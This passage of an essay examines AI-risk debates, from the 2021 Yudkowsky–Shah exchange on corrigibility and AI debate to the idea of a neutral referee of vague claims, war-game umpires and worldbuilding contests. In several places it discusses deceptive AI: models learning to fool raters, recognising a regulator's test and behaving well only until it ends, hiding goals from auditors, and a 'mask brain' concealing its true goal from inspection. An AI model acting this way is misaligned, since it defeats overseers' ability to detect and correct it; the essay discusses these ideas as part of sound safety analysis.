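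Much of the next day's discussion was about the meaning of "corrigibility". Yudkowsky had introduced the term for whatever would keep an AI from wanting to kill its makers after they built it slightly wrong. Shah had been using it for an AI that works out what people want and then does it. Such an AI might accept correction while it was still learning but refuse it once it was sure it knew what people wanted. The two specialists had argued about corrigibility for some time before they discovered that they meant different things by it.

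Shah still did not understand why Yudkowsky was so confident. He could usually agree that a *guarantee* of safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but he did not see why failing to solve it meant near-certain death. He had noted a similar difference in confidence in an earlier issue of his newsletter, *AN #80*, where he observed that MIRI seemed to feel it had very strong arguments, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano found them plausible but not extremely strong.

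Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to rockets. A new rocket can explode without any special mistake, he said, because the forces are large compared with what the materials can take. He thought optimists were like people planning their first software project, who will learn better when it fails. Shah proposed a bet on whether alignment researchers become more pessimistic as they see their ideas fail. They never made the bet, because the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everyone.

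### Shah's story about AI debate

On 13 November Shah asked why Yudkowsky was so pessimistic about letting a human and an AI together supervise another AI. Yudkowsky asked for a more concrete version, either one that Shah expected to work or one in which Shah had already marked the first point where he expected it to fail.

Shah chose debate, a technique in which two AIs argue over a question in front of a human judge and training rewards the winner. The judge may know much less than either AI, but each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once an AI points it out, even if they could never have found it alone.

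Yudkowsky asked what the debates would be about and which pivotal act they were leading up to. Shah said they would start with easy questions, such as mathematical proofs and matters of fact. Later the AIs would debate questions like whether a minimum wage is a good idea. The last questions would be roughly about what to do next to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky suggested that an answer by then might be a string of DNA letters to email to some address, with directions for mixing the proteins that arrive by courier. Shah agreed that it could be, but added that the judges would consider the AIs' reasoning, not just the results of carrying out the plan.

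Then Yudkowsky asked what happens if each AI tells the humans that the other one's plan is murderous. Shah replied that if the training had generalised perfectly, there should be a large tree of arguments justifying the plan in terms people can understand.

Yudkowsky could usefully have kept asking questions here, such as how the judge would find a false branch in the tree and how long it would take. Instead, he said that he flatly disbelieved the whole development scheme. He expected that people would never get the successors of GPT-4 to design interesting new things by reasoning in text, and that meanwhile an imaginary descendant of MuZero, which he called Living Zero, would learn to do so and end the world.

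Shah asked whether the objection, then, was that debate would not scale, rather than that it was unsafe. Yudkowsky said that strategies like this one had mostly stayed too abstract to count as hypotheses at all. Shah wondered what detail was missing, since people could already program a "stupidly inefficient" version of what he had described. Yudkowsky told him to describe it, and he did:

1. A human sets a question.
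2. Two copies of the same neural network answer it at the same time.
3. The copies have a conversation about their answers.
4. A human judge decides which answer is better.
5. A training algorithm rewards the copy that gave it and updates the network.

Yudkowsky asked whether the copies had also played video games or had only ever seen text. Shah said text would do for this version and readily agreed that it couldn't compete with Living Zero. Shah asked again what "too abstract" had meant. Yudkowsky explained that he had never gotten Christiano to say anything as concrete as what Shah had already told him.

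That comes close to conceding the point. Shah had supplied a procedure that a programmer could follow, and Yudkowsky's main objection was now a forecast that AIs trained this way would not become capable enough. That forecast has held up poorly, since language models did learn to reason at length in text and now prove new theorems that way. Yudkowsky had allowed that small changes in design might upset his prediction, and he expected the resulting AI to be as dangerous as Living Zero. But Shah had guessed that some fairly simple training scheme would produce capable enough AI using text alone, and that guess has held up much better. This doesn't show that debate would be safe. Still, both men had said enough about how AI would develop for later readers to compare their predictions.

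Shah then asked Yudkowsky what would fail next if the text-trained AI did become capable enough and its good behaviour "magically" carried over to new tasks. Yudkowsky responded by asking what would be inside such an AI. He argued that to predict what scientists write, it would need some inner process that does the work of science. If people don't picture that process, they can imagine the AI as powerful one moment and safe the next.

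Shah doubted he could give a good answer, but he offered some ingredients of one. The AI would believe that much of its text describes an outside world. It would treat some claims about that world as true and have ways of deriving new ones, including claims about how to build things. Yudkowsky asked whether it would pursue goals while solving scientific problems, as human scientists do. Shah thought it would do something similar.

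Shah also saw that his own question was flawed from Yudkowsky's point of view, because supposing that good behaviour magically carries over means supposing that there is no alignment problem. Yudkowsky agreed emphatically. He compared optimists to alchemists who hope for a metal that shines like gold, is hard like steel and heals itself like flesh, and who can keep hoping only because they don't know what produces each property.

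Nobody can test the DNA string by trying it out, so Shah's story depends on habits the AI learned while arguing about proofs and the minimum wage. He covered this step by "assuming perfect generalisation", and that was the gap in his story. He stated the assumption openly, which made the gap easy to find, but he had no mechanism that would make the assumption true.

Shah had also found a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. He pointed out that human scientists pursue goals without trying to take over the world to do better science. He agreed that a capable AI with a bad goal would be deadly, but he wanted to know why its goal would be bad, and Yudkowsky's answers seemed to him to assume that it would be.

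Yudkowsky returned to this in a later addition to the log and gave two broad reasons. One was that an AI can learn the wrong goal from its training, like the agent that went to the coin's old spot. His own example was that natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, and humans went on to build Moon rockets. The other was that people make predictable errors when they rate an AI's behaviour, so an AI that learned exactly what earns high ratings would learn that deceiving the raters works.

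Both mechanisms are real, but Shah had already listed several similar arguments and still did not see what made catastrophe nearly certain. The log contains no reply from him to the addition, and he reported no change in his overall view. After his own debate, Ngo reported that he had moved about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be to coordinate.

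### Who acted as referee?

No one in the log had the job of flagging vague claims, and no one proposed giving it to anyone. It isn't clear whether the conversation had a moderator. Ngo thanked Yudkowsky and Soares for their "discussion and moderation", but he meant his own debate and didn't say what the moderation involved. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the series, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and in this log he mostly contributed quotations, a link and announcements.

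Soares came closest to helping the discussion along. He rephrased one of Yudkowsky's points, hoping it would make sense to Shah. He also suggested that Shah try to state which problems MIRI still considered hard, and he judged the result "passable". While Yudkowsky and Shah were arguing about whether optimists are naive, Soares proposed that Shah name a concrete scenario in which things go well, so that Yudkowsky could object to specific points. He added that Yudkowsky could perhaps do the reverse. Soares made this proposal as a participant who shared Yudkowsky's views and argued for them. Shah went to bed soon afterwards.

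Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, seconded the idea as "a voice from the audience". He said he had learned some things from the abstract discussion, but progress had felt more tangible when they were talking about MuZero.

Yudkowsky and Shah flagged each other's vague claims themselves. Yudkowsky asked for "further concreteness", and Shah interrupted the MuZero story to get more detail about its beginning. This mostly worked, because both were willing to answer. It worked less well when Yudkowsky switched from the question of the two accusing AIs to doubting that such AIs would exist, because no neutral person was there to bring him back to it.

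### Sentences that are merely "not absurd"

Bensinger (2022) opened the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread on LessWrong for questions about the whole series. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced that Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah would answer them on Wednesday, 2 March. Forum member Vaniver wrote in the thread, mostly in response to things Ngo had written, that Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one connected picture of the world. Vaniver complained that other people often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd", meaning they could pass a quick check, rather than describe their "mainline", the course of events they actually expected.

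Vaniver wasn't sure why. The others may also have had complete pictures but been worse at describing them, or less interested in doing so. They may have thought differently. Or Yudkowsky's picture may have been as narrow as everyone else's, and he was more confident that it applied widely.

Shah replied that many such sentences are not meant as predictions. For example, he might say that with unlimited capacity for oversight, we could understand everything about an AI and re-engineer it to be safe. He doesn't expect anyone to have that capacity, but he says this to persuade listeners that good enough oversight would solve alignment. When he says "maybe X happens", he means that he thinks X is probable enough to mention. He didn't see why anyone should favour a single mainline scenario for something as uncertain as the future.

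This is a fair answer, since people often say things in arguments that they don't intend as forecasts. But Vaniver wasn't persuaded by his example, and objected that even with perfect oversight somebody might steal the AI's code and run it before it was safe. Shah had meant to set theft aside and talk only about the technical problem. He asked whether that had really been so hard to see, and Vaniver said that it hadn't been obvious. Eventually Shah suggested dropping the example. He normally used it against people who think that a malicious superintelligence can defeat any oversight, and it made little sense outside that argument. So the example did have a purpose other than forecasting, but an attentive reader couldn't tell what it was. Asking Shah whether he was predicting it would have been a quick way to find out.

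Christiano said that he too thinks in terms of many possible worlds, but that arguing over any one of them is difficult because every detailed future is improbable. When Yudkowsky calls a hopeful story implausible, he may mean that it breaks a rule he believes holds in all futures, while his opponent may think he means only that the details are unlikely.

Soares thought probabilities were beside the point. People keep track of many futures at once by thinking about their properties, and they can miss that some of those properties conflict. He compared this to claiming you can picture a number that is both even and odd. Giving 14 as an even number and 7 as an odd one doesn't support the claim, because a single number has to have both properties. He said almost nobody visibly tries to do the equivalent for hopeful stories about AGI, and he asked Shah to describe one hopeful world to Yudkowsky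 in great detail the next time they talked.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, defended the same exercise. He argued that anyone who writes down the conditions for a mathematical model should look for one example that meets all of them, even an unlikely one, because a single example shows that the conditions don't contradict each other.

Shah agreed that this was very useful, and said he had done it when he described debate. He believed he had given a fairly concrete answer every time he was asked for one. In the log, he mostly did, although he struggled to describe the inside of an AI trained on text.

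Shah also explained why his story had not ended up as a plausible world. Yudkowsky wanted so much detail that Shah described a "stupidly inefficient" version instead of the one he would really expect. He was also trying to show only that the technical properties could exist together, so he left out social ones, such as who owns the AIs, who pays the judges and whether anyone is racing a competitor. The demand for detail had led him to argue that something was possible rather than forecast what would happen. Although Shah answered the questions, Soares still didn't have the hopeful world he had asked for.

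### Does vagueness favour optimism?

Near the end of the log, Yudkowsky restated his thesis more strongly, saying that any consistent, reasonable story about underlying mechanisms will give you a less optimistic forecast than freely combining the properties you would like. Shah did not understand why that should be true of every such story. In the thread, he also called it a weak claim, because combining all the most optimistic properties gives roughly no chance of doom, and his own estimate was much higher.

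He and Vaniver then argued about whether ignoring the connections between properties makes people too optimistic. The correct probability that two things are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

Someone who overlooks the connection between A and B multiplies P(A) by P(B) instead. Vaniver's example was again a number that is both even and odd. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so the shortcut gives 25%, but the right answer is zero. Shah replied with the example of a number that is both even and divisible by 4. The shortcut gives one half times one quarter, or 12.5%, but every number divisible by 4 is even, so the right answer is 25%. The shortcut therefore gives too high a probability when the properties conflict and too low a probability when they tend to occur together.

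Vaniver cited an analysis of meat grown from cells, in which larger tanks do better on some criteria and smaller tanks do better on others. Forecasts seemed to assume progress on all the criteria at once, as if a tank could be both much larger and much smaller. Shah cited OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota. Playing well seemed to require long-range planning, teamwork, an understanding of causes and several other abilities, and people thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would show them all. But a standard training algorithm with a few additions was enough.

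Vaniver had a better argument than the example about numbers. People who want AI to go well are usually searching for a plan. If they compare fifty plans and choose the one that looks best, they will tend to choose one with a conflict they haven't noticed, because unnoticed conflicts make a plan look better than it is. Shah agreed that estimating and then searching this way produces systematic errors, but denied doing anything like it. He said he was estimating what the world might be like and then asking if a given proposal would work in it.

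On this account, Yudkowsky's thesis is more convincing about people choosing an alignment plan than about people estimating the chance of disaster. Many researchers do both and may not notice when they switch. How often the hoped-for properties of AI conflict, and how often they occur together as they did in Dota, is an empirical question, and Vaniver and Shah had one example each.

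## What does a referee of vague claims do?

A referee's only job in the 2021 chat would have been to interrupt whenever Yudkowsky or Shah said something too vague to assess, and ask what it meant. The referee would not have ruled on whether debate between AIs is safe, or whether a descendant of MuZero would end the world. A referee should let "The Moon will be gone by Friday" pass, because the claim is clear even though it is false.

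A moderator can keep both speakers to time and topic even if neither makes sense. An opponent wants the claim to fail, and a judge, like the human one in Shah's story about AI debate, has to pick a winner, which means weighing the claims as well as understanding them.

One person can do several of these jobs, but the jobs conflict. A moderator who is running late has a reason to let a vague claim go, and a judge who keeps asking one side to clarify may improve that side's case.

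### Why an opponent's complaint counts for less

Opponents often call each other's claims vague. When Shah and Yudkowsky argued, each thought the other's side lacked concreteness. Both may have been right, but an opponent's complaint is weak evidence, because opponents have a reason to call clear claims vague too.

Suppose half of all claims are vague, and an opponent objects to 80% of the vague ones and 60% of the clear ones, because objecting is easy and puts the speaker on the defensive. A neutral referee also flags 80% of the vague claims but only 20% of the clear ones. The opponent's objections are then right 57% of the time (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)), not much better than a coin toss, while the referee's flags are right 80% of the time (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2)). These numbers are invented, but they show that the referee's advantage can come entirely from raising fewer false alarms.

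This applies only to the bare complaint that something is vague. If an opponent says, "A minute ago you used 'aligned' to mean obedient, and now you're using it to mean good," anyone can check that, so it doesn't matter who noticed. Opponents may even be the best people to notice such shifts, since they usually know the subject and are looking for faults.

### Four questions to ask about a claim

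The best-known test for vagueness comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make choices under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, one of its founders, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every event and measurable quantity, past, present and future, but has no judgement. An event passes the test if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking what you meant.

Because the clairvoyant lacks judgement, "AI will go well" fails the test. The clairvoyant can tell you how many people died of an AI-designed virus in 2034, but not whether 2034 was a good year. "Before 2030, the American government will order a company to withdraw an AI model" does much better, though the clairvoyant might still ask whether the order counts if a court cancels it a week later. Some question like this always remains, because outside formal systems such as mathematics, nobody can define an event completely.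 A referee should stop asking once the answers would no longer affect the argument.

The test doesn't work well for claims about causes, which make up most of a success story. Suppose Carla says that a treaty will prevent a catastrophe. The clairvoyant sees a treaty and no catastrophe, but can't tell whether the treaty prevented one, because that depends on what would have happened without it. So a referee needs other questions too.

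One question a referee can ask is "Can you give an example?" In his exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky recalls how the physicist Richard Feynman heard a professor use the term "essential objects" in class and asked whether a brick was one. Everybody in the room had a different idea of what would make a brick an essential object, and presumably they hadn't noticed until he asked.

Another question is "Who does this?" The sentence "Safeguards will be put in place" leaves out who will do it. If Carla has to name somebody, she may realise that the company could add the safeguards but has no reason to, while the ministry has a reason to but can't.

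The last question is "What would we see if this step failed?" The table for Larch's plan gave an answer for each step. Sometimes the true answer is "Nothing, until it was too late." That is alarming but clear, so the referee should let it stand and leave the other side to use it.

Few claims need all four questions. A forecast needs to pass the clairvoyant's test, and a step in a story usually needs somebody to carry it out. Carla can hope for something without defining it, as long as she doesn't base an argument on it.

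### A conversation with a referee

In this invented conversation, Mina is the referee, and Carla is arguing with a pessimist called Dev.

Carla starts with "Regulators will step in before anything really bad happens." Mina stops her and asks which regulators she means, and whether a warning letter would count as stepping in. Carla says she means that by the end of 2029 the American government will have the legal power to block a model's release, and will use it before an AI accident kills 1,000 people. When Dev asks how sure she is, she says about 50%, down from the 90% she would have given a minute earlier.

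She hasn't learned anything about regulators in that minute. Her first sentence was compatible with more futures than her second, so she was right to be more confident in it, but it was also less informative.

Dev replies that a smart enough AI will get round any regulator. Mina flags this too, because if an AI fails to get round the regulator, Dev can say it wasn't smart enough, so nothing could count against his claim. She asks for an example, and Dev describes a model that recognises the regulator's test and behaves well until the test is over. Then she asks what they would see if he were wrong. Dev suggests a trial like the one for Larch's A0, with deliberately trained schemers among the ordinary models. If the regulator's test caught nearly all of them, he would have to reconsider.

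Then Carla says, "In the last four audits, each new model hid its goals from the testers less often than the one before." Mina flags it, because Carla hasn't said who is making the models more honest, or how.

This time Mina is wrong. Carla points out that anyone can look up the four audits. Dev would be glad to see the claim thrown out, but he admits that he understands and even believes it. He doesn't expect the trend to continue once models get better at spotting tests. Mina withdraws the flag.

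Mina mistook the claim's lack of explanation for vagueness. Pressing Carla for an explanation is Dev's job, not Mina's. Mina could have caught her mistake by asking Dev what would make the claim false. If an opponent can answer that and the speaker agrees with the answer, the claim is usually clear enough.

### Umpires, facilitators and question writers

Armies have used umpires in war games for about two hundred years. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reviews what they have learned, to apply it to AI systems that grade other AIs' work. In the 1820s, umpires in the Prussian game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to work out what a cannon did to a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many umpires used their own judgement instead, because the rules were too slow. Current handbooks call these methods rigid and free, and also recognise a semi-rigid method in which the umpire may overrule the result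 the rules give.

An umpire in a war game decides whether a move succeeds, which a referee of vague claims doesn't do, but the umpire first has to know what the move is. If a player announces, "We lock down our data centres," that could mean new passwords or soldiers at the gate. An umpire who picks one and rolls the dice hides the vagueness from everyone else. Epstein describes a known failure of war games, the "hand wave", in which events break the game's rules because the umpires haven't kept track of their assumptions. The remedy is to write down the main assumptions behind each ruling. A referee could serve the same purpose by sending the move back and asking the player which meaning they intend.

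Epstein also tested how often AI umpires disagree with themselves, using 378 actions from nine games about an AI security incident. For each action, a player stated the odds of success, the umpire turned these into a target number, and a 20-sided die settled the result. Epstein kept the die rolls the same, so an outcome could change only if the ruling changed. When an AI ruled twice on the same actions, 14 to 16% of the outcomes changed if it judged freely, and 3 to 6% changed if it started from the rulebook's number and adjusted it.

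Epstein expected some difference, since an umpire who starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. For the same reason, a referee who asks the same four questions of every claim will probably be more consistent than one who goes by whether a claim sounds vague. The percentages may be quite different, though, because spotting vagueness is a different task from ruling on a move. A referee can also be consistent and still be bad, for example by flagging every sentence that contains the word "probably".

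The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise in which people play out the arrival of very capable AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, and his first instruction was to roll some dice. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

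An exercise like this settles the question "Who does this?" before play begins by giving everybody a role. In Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame*, which adapts the AI Futures exercise to the future of animal welfare, players stayed in character as governments, AI labs, farming companies, funders and others for four rounds. A player who says "Safeguards will be put in place" has to put them in place herself or persuade another player to do it.

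The facilitator has a harder time because players invent strategies that nobody prepared for, and the facilitator has to decide on the spot what happens next. One participant in the AI Futures exercise wanted accurate responses to the players' more creative ideas, but felt the facilitator had time only for quick, improvised ones. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), one facilitator can often run a whole tabletop exercise, but a separate team, known as a white cell, sometimes makes the rulings so that players don't doubt the facilitator's objectivity. A facilitator also has to finish the game by the end of the day, which is a good reason to guess what a player meant and move on.

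People who write questions for forecasting tournaments do much of a referee's work before anyone makes a claim. They specify the event, the deadline and the evidence that will decide the outcome, as in the question about North Korea's bomb. This leaves little doubt about what a forecaster's answer means, even if the answer is badly wrong.

This works best for events that are near and easy to verify. *Improving judgments of existential risk* gives the example of a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. A tournament can track the odds of smaller events that might lead to such a war, and score the forecasts in time to be useful. Arguments about the longer run tend to stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims. A referee wouldn't solve that problem, but could at least make sure that the claims really conflict, for example by checking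 that two people who disagree about "a safe transition to superintelligence" mean the same thing by it.

### Three debates without a referee

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a public debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. The debate had a moderator, and the audience voted before and after.

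A referee would have flagged the motion itself as vague. LeCun suggested that AI didn't pose the threat in the motion because people would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit that there was a threat so that they would solve it. Someone could agree with all of this and still not know how to vote, because the motion doesn't make clear whether the threat is what remains after people have done their best or what they face if they do nothing. The motion also didn't specify a date or a kind of AI. Yet all four debaters and the moderator spent time on how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it.

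LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. LeCun thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, though it wouldn't come from language models. Mitchell thought AI would not be able to threaten humanity in the foreseeable future, but never said how many years she meant. A neutral person could have asked her for a number. Her opponents could have asked too, but LeCun, as her partner, had little reason to, since the answer might have exposed a split in their team.

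We can learn little from the vote. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion at the start, and the share was a few points lower at the end. At least one person couldn't load the voting page, so the people who voted at the end may not have been typical of the audience. Even a perfect count would be hard to interpret, because the larger side has more people to lose. If 12% of each side changed their minds, a split of 67 to 33 would become 63 to 37, and the side that started behind would appear to have won even though both sides had been equally persuasive.

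Scott Alexander (2026) agrees with Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that in-person debates are confrontational and bad for truth-seeking. But a debate can be less confrontational than the one in Toronto if nobody has to win it.

Yudkowsky had one of these in August 2026, at a conference called ILIAD III. His partner was Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution and one of the inventors of the debate technique that Shah had chosen for his story. According to the transcript by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky began by proposing that they take turns stating beliefs that the other might reject. The listener would hold a hand near the floor for slight disagreement and high up for strong disagreement. They would discuss a subject in depth only after this survey, and they later chose scalable oversight.

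Yudkowsky went first and said he expected "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligence, to be more or less beyond current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving corrected the height of his hand once, then indicated strong disagreement.

This took a few seconds and let them find out where they disagreed before spending an hour on it. Yudkowsky and Shah might have spent less time on transparency in 2021 if they had started this way.

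But a raised hand shows only how much somebody disagrees, not what they disagree with. Irving might have thought that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky believed, or that institutions were more capable. The phrase "close neighbors" could cover a slightly better-funded government agency or a worldwide treaty organisation with armed inspectors, so Irving and Yudkowsky could have had different institutions in mind. A referee could have asked Yudkowsky for one example of a close neighbour before Irving raised his hand.

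In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel expected a debate and asked both of them for probabilities and for predictions about 2027, but they agreed much more than he had thought they would. Erdil put the chance that AI will overtake every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to require a serious plan, so once they had given numbers, it was clear that their disagreement mattered less than it had seemed to.

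Patel could not be a neutral referee, because he had already argued on his podcast that extreme superintelligence might come soon. He also introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless AI companies slow down substantially, humans will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years. That is a different prediction, and a conditional one. Kokotajlo caught the mistake because it was about his own view, and he got to speak soon enough to fix it.

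Nobody corrected some loose wording that affected both guests. Patel asked about "extreme superintelligence". Erdil answered with a 10 to 20% chance, over the next three years, of a feedback loop in which AIs speed up AI research so much that the field makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Patel's written summary changed this to a chance of about 20% that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert. The deadlines are most of a year apart, and an AI can be better than any human expert without being extremely superintelligent. Erdil might give similar odds for all three, but a referee would have asked him whether he does.

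The predictions for 2027 were easier to check. Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The clairvoyant could easily judge the laundry prediction, but might ask what counts as beating a game that has no ending.

### Can a referee do harm?

None of these examples measures whether a referee improves a discussion. Epstein compared umpires with one another, not games with and without an umpire, and the three debates differed in too many ways to attribute their results to the lack of a referee. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could pair optimists with pessimists, give half the pairs a referee, and ask outsiders to read the transcripts and write down what each speaker predicts. If the referees helped, speakers in the refereed pairs would more often agree that the outsiders had stated their predictions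 correctly. Until someone has such results, the objections to referees deserve at least as much attention as the hopes for them.

A referee may share one side's assumptions without noticing. Somebody who has worked in technology for thirty years may hear "The market will punish unsafe companies" as fact and "The AI will want to preserve itself" as mysticism. Both claims have gaps, but that referee would flag only the second. The war-game theorist Stephen Downes-Martin, whom Epstein cites, calls the umpire the dominant player, because whoever decides the outcomes of moves controls the world the players see. He recommends studying umpires' behaviour in the same way as players'. A referee of vague claims has less power, but still decides what people spend their time explaining.

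Counting the flags against each side can mislead as a check for bias. One side may be vaguer, in which case a fair referee should flag it more. An even count can also hide many bad decisions. When Epstein replaced the rulebook with a panel of four AIs, 40 of the 378 outcomes changed, but the total number of successes moved by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. It would be better to have the referee record a reason for each flag, so that people on both sides can review the reasons afterwards. Two referees, one from each camp, could also work together and flag only what both find vague. They would miss some vague claims, but it would be hard to accuse them of favouring either side.

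People also need to be able to say half-formed things. Most ideas are vague at first, and a researcher who expects a flag for every loose phrase may keep quiet or repeat something safe. Shah's improvised example of an AI that answers emails was one of the most useful parts of the 2021 exchange. Downes-Martin warns that methods which assume people already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights". The best solution is probably for speakers to say when they are thinking aloud, and for the referee to wait to flag an idea until somebody uses it as a premise.

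The objection about false precision is harder to answer. Carla soon learns that "a good chance" gets flagged and "73% by 2031" doesn't, so she starts giving numbers like that whether or not she has any basis for them. The clairvoyant's test can't catch this, because it only checks whether the event is clearly defined. A referee can reduce the temptation by accepting ranges and "I don't know" as answers. Some war-game designers let people vote "not sure", and count those votes as a sign of how important and divisive a question is. Kent's analysts could likewise call something "possible" without giving a probability.

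The event itself can also become falsely precise. When Mina pressed Carla about regulators, Carla replaced "anything really bad" with an accident that kills 1,000 people. That made her claim checkable, but she doesn't care about the number 1,000. The government could block one model in 2029, without any accident, and lose control of a much more dangerous one in 2032. Carla would then win her bet with Dev despite being wrong about what they were arguing about. Once the claim is clear, a good referee would therefore ask her whether it is still the claim she wanted to make.

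## How have group exercises drawn out such stories?

A referee can only assess claims that somebody has made, and most people who expect AI to go well have never written down how that would happen. Since 2021, several groups have tried to draw out such stories by giving participants a prompt, some rules, and an audience to read or hear the results. Most organisers asked for any plausible future, good or bad, and few asked only for success stories.

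### Write, criticise, amend

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, held an online Vignettes Workshop on 25 and 26 June 2021. Katja Grace organised it with Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project. AI Impacts (2021) asked people to write a plausible future history of the world, challenge the implausible parts of each other's histories, then amend their own and repeat. Writers didn't need literary talent, or even realistic views to begin with, and people could come just to criticise.

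AI Impacts offered two sample challenges. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" In the other, a writer whose story has twenty nations promise not to build AI agents is asked to say more about why and how. Only the second is a referee's question, because the first disputes the story.

Somebody posted a short vignette, without names or dates, under the announcement. In it, AI becomes good at generating persuasive ideologies. Believers fill the universities and crowd out real research, and some small civil wars break out. Society struggles to make chips as good as before, and people lose the technology for generating ideologies because its developers never shared it widely. After many stagnant years, people have become immune to the ideologies and are ready to take up science again. The vignette gives a cause for most of these events, so a critic can question specific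 steps. For instance, a critic could ask why no country keeps its researchers off the internet and its chip factories running, and the writer would have to explain that or change the story.

The workshop was part of a longer effort. According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the effort's first purpose was to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions. These included both extinction scenarios and proposed safe scenarios, so optimists and pessimists faced the same demand. Checking could continue after the workshop because AI Impacts invites criticism, "especially of departures from realism", in *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, a collection that includes the vignettes.

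A writer could still end the story before superintelligence, where a success story has most to explain. Kokotajlo's own *What 2026 looks like*, which came out six weeks after the workshop, stops before that point. The Centre for Future Generations distinguishes it from most scenario work because it follows a single future in detail. One version has "Daniel's median future" in its title, so he meant it as a forecast, and readers can now compare it with what happened. As for what the organisers learned, they called an earlier, smaller trial "fun and interesting".

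### A contest with the ending fixed in advance

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* (2022) set much stricter rules. The institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies towards good uses, asked for a plausible and appealing world in 2045 where AGI had existed for at least five years. The rules also required that the United States, the European Union and China had kept a steady if uneasy balance of power, that the world had avoided major wars and other catastrophes, and that the future looked bright. The institute fixed this end state in the hope that entrants would concentrate on how the world had avoided disaster.

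Each entry had four parts:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as economic growth, for each year
- two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in somebody's life in 2045
- answers to 14 questions, nearly all of them in under 250 words
- an original piece of art, music, video or the like

The institute put entrants at a disadvantage if they covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified them if they covered fewer than ten. A full timeline therefore had at least 46 events and 23 figures, and nobody could jump from 2025 to a happy 2045. But readers learn little about causes from a list of events. The institute's own example of an event, "X invented", leaves out who invented it and why.

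Entrants had to explain the causes in their answers, which had tight word limits. The first question, about how the world had kept AGI safe and under control, had a limit of 250 words. The limit was also 250 for the question about how people find fulfilment, and 500 for the one about national decision-making. The two stories could total 2,000 words.

Some readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the conditions contradicted each other. They expected superintelligence soon after AGI and couldn't believe that today's balance of power would survive it. One commenter suggested that, since "AGI" is ambiguous, an entrant could apply the word to whatever AI exists seven years before everything changes, and set the story two years before the change. Kokotajlo suggested a story in which a superintelligent AI holds all the real power, but humans have asked it to hand out new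 technology slowly and leave many decisions to the old governments. The rules could thus allow both a story set before AI has transformed the world and one in which AI already runs it.

Kokotajlo's main worry was that entrants would play "on easy mode". He imagined asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would write about a virus less infectious and less deadly than the real one, and about masks and vaccines that worked better. A government that planned from those stories might impose lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the virus.

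To fix this, he proposed separating what people can change from what they can't. A writer should describe the background as it probably is, including how hard alignment is, and then add actions, however difficult, that lead to a good outcome. Under this rule, the story of Larch may include a licensing law that would be very hard to pass, but it may not simply assume that AIs are bad at hiding their goals. One of the organisers agreed that luck was less interesting than agency, and said the institute would think about adjusting the rules.

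The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* lists 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 finalists. According to a University of Bristol account by one of the finalist teams, members of the public then had a month to say whether the worlds inspired them and whether they would like to live there, after which the institute decided the prizes. Both questions are about the end state, so someone who found a world delightful but impossible could have answered yes to both.

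### What the winning entries left out

Mako Yass won the first prize of $20,000. While still a finalist, Yass (2022), in *Appendix to Bridging Demonstration*, complained that the format hadn't given him much opportunity to lay out the details, and that many readers had probably assumed he had none. In fact his story rested on a plan with definite steps:

1. Researchers work out how an AI stores its knowledge by searching for patterns that any such store should contain, such as the relations between the sky, the sea and the colour blue.
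2. They use this to put questions directly to the AI's internal processes, and so avoid the part of it that speaks English and might lie.
3. They ask what it expects to happen if it gets free access to the internet. One question is how many human-shaped skeletons, roughly speaking, the solar system will contain in a thousand years.
4. If the answers are alarming, they take them to world leaders, who now have evidence of a present danger and agree to stop racing.

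The question about skeletons would pass the clairvoyant's test, and it has the same weakness. Yass admitted that its answer could be the same whether people had gone extinct or had chosen to take some other form.

Yass also described how step 2, the main mechanism in his winning story, could fail. An AI that expects the inspection might build a "mask brain" that sincerely believes itself friendly, while a small hidden part keeps the original goal. Yass had thought of this problem before the deadline but set it aside to finish the entry. In the appendix, he offered a few rough ideas under the heading "I don't know how to prevent this".

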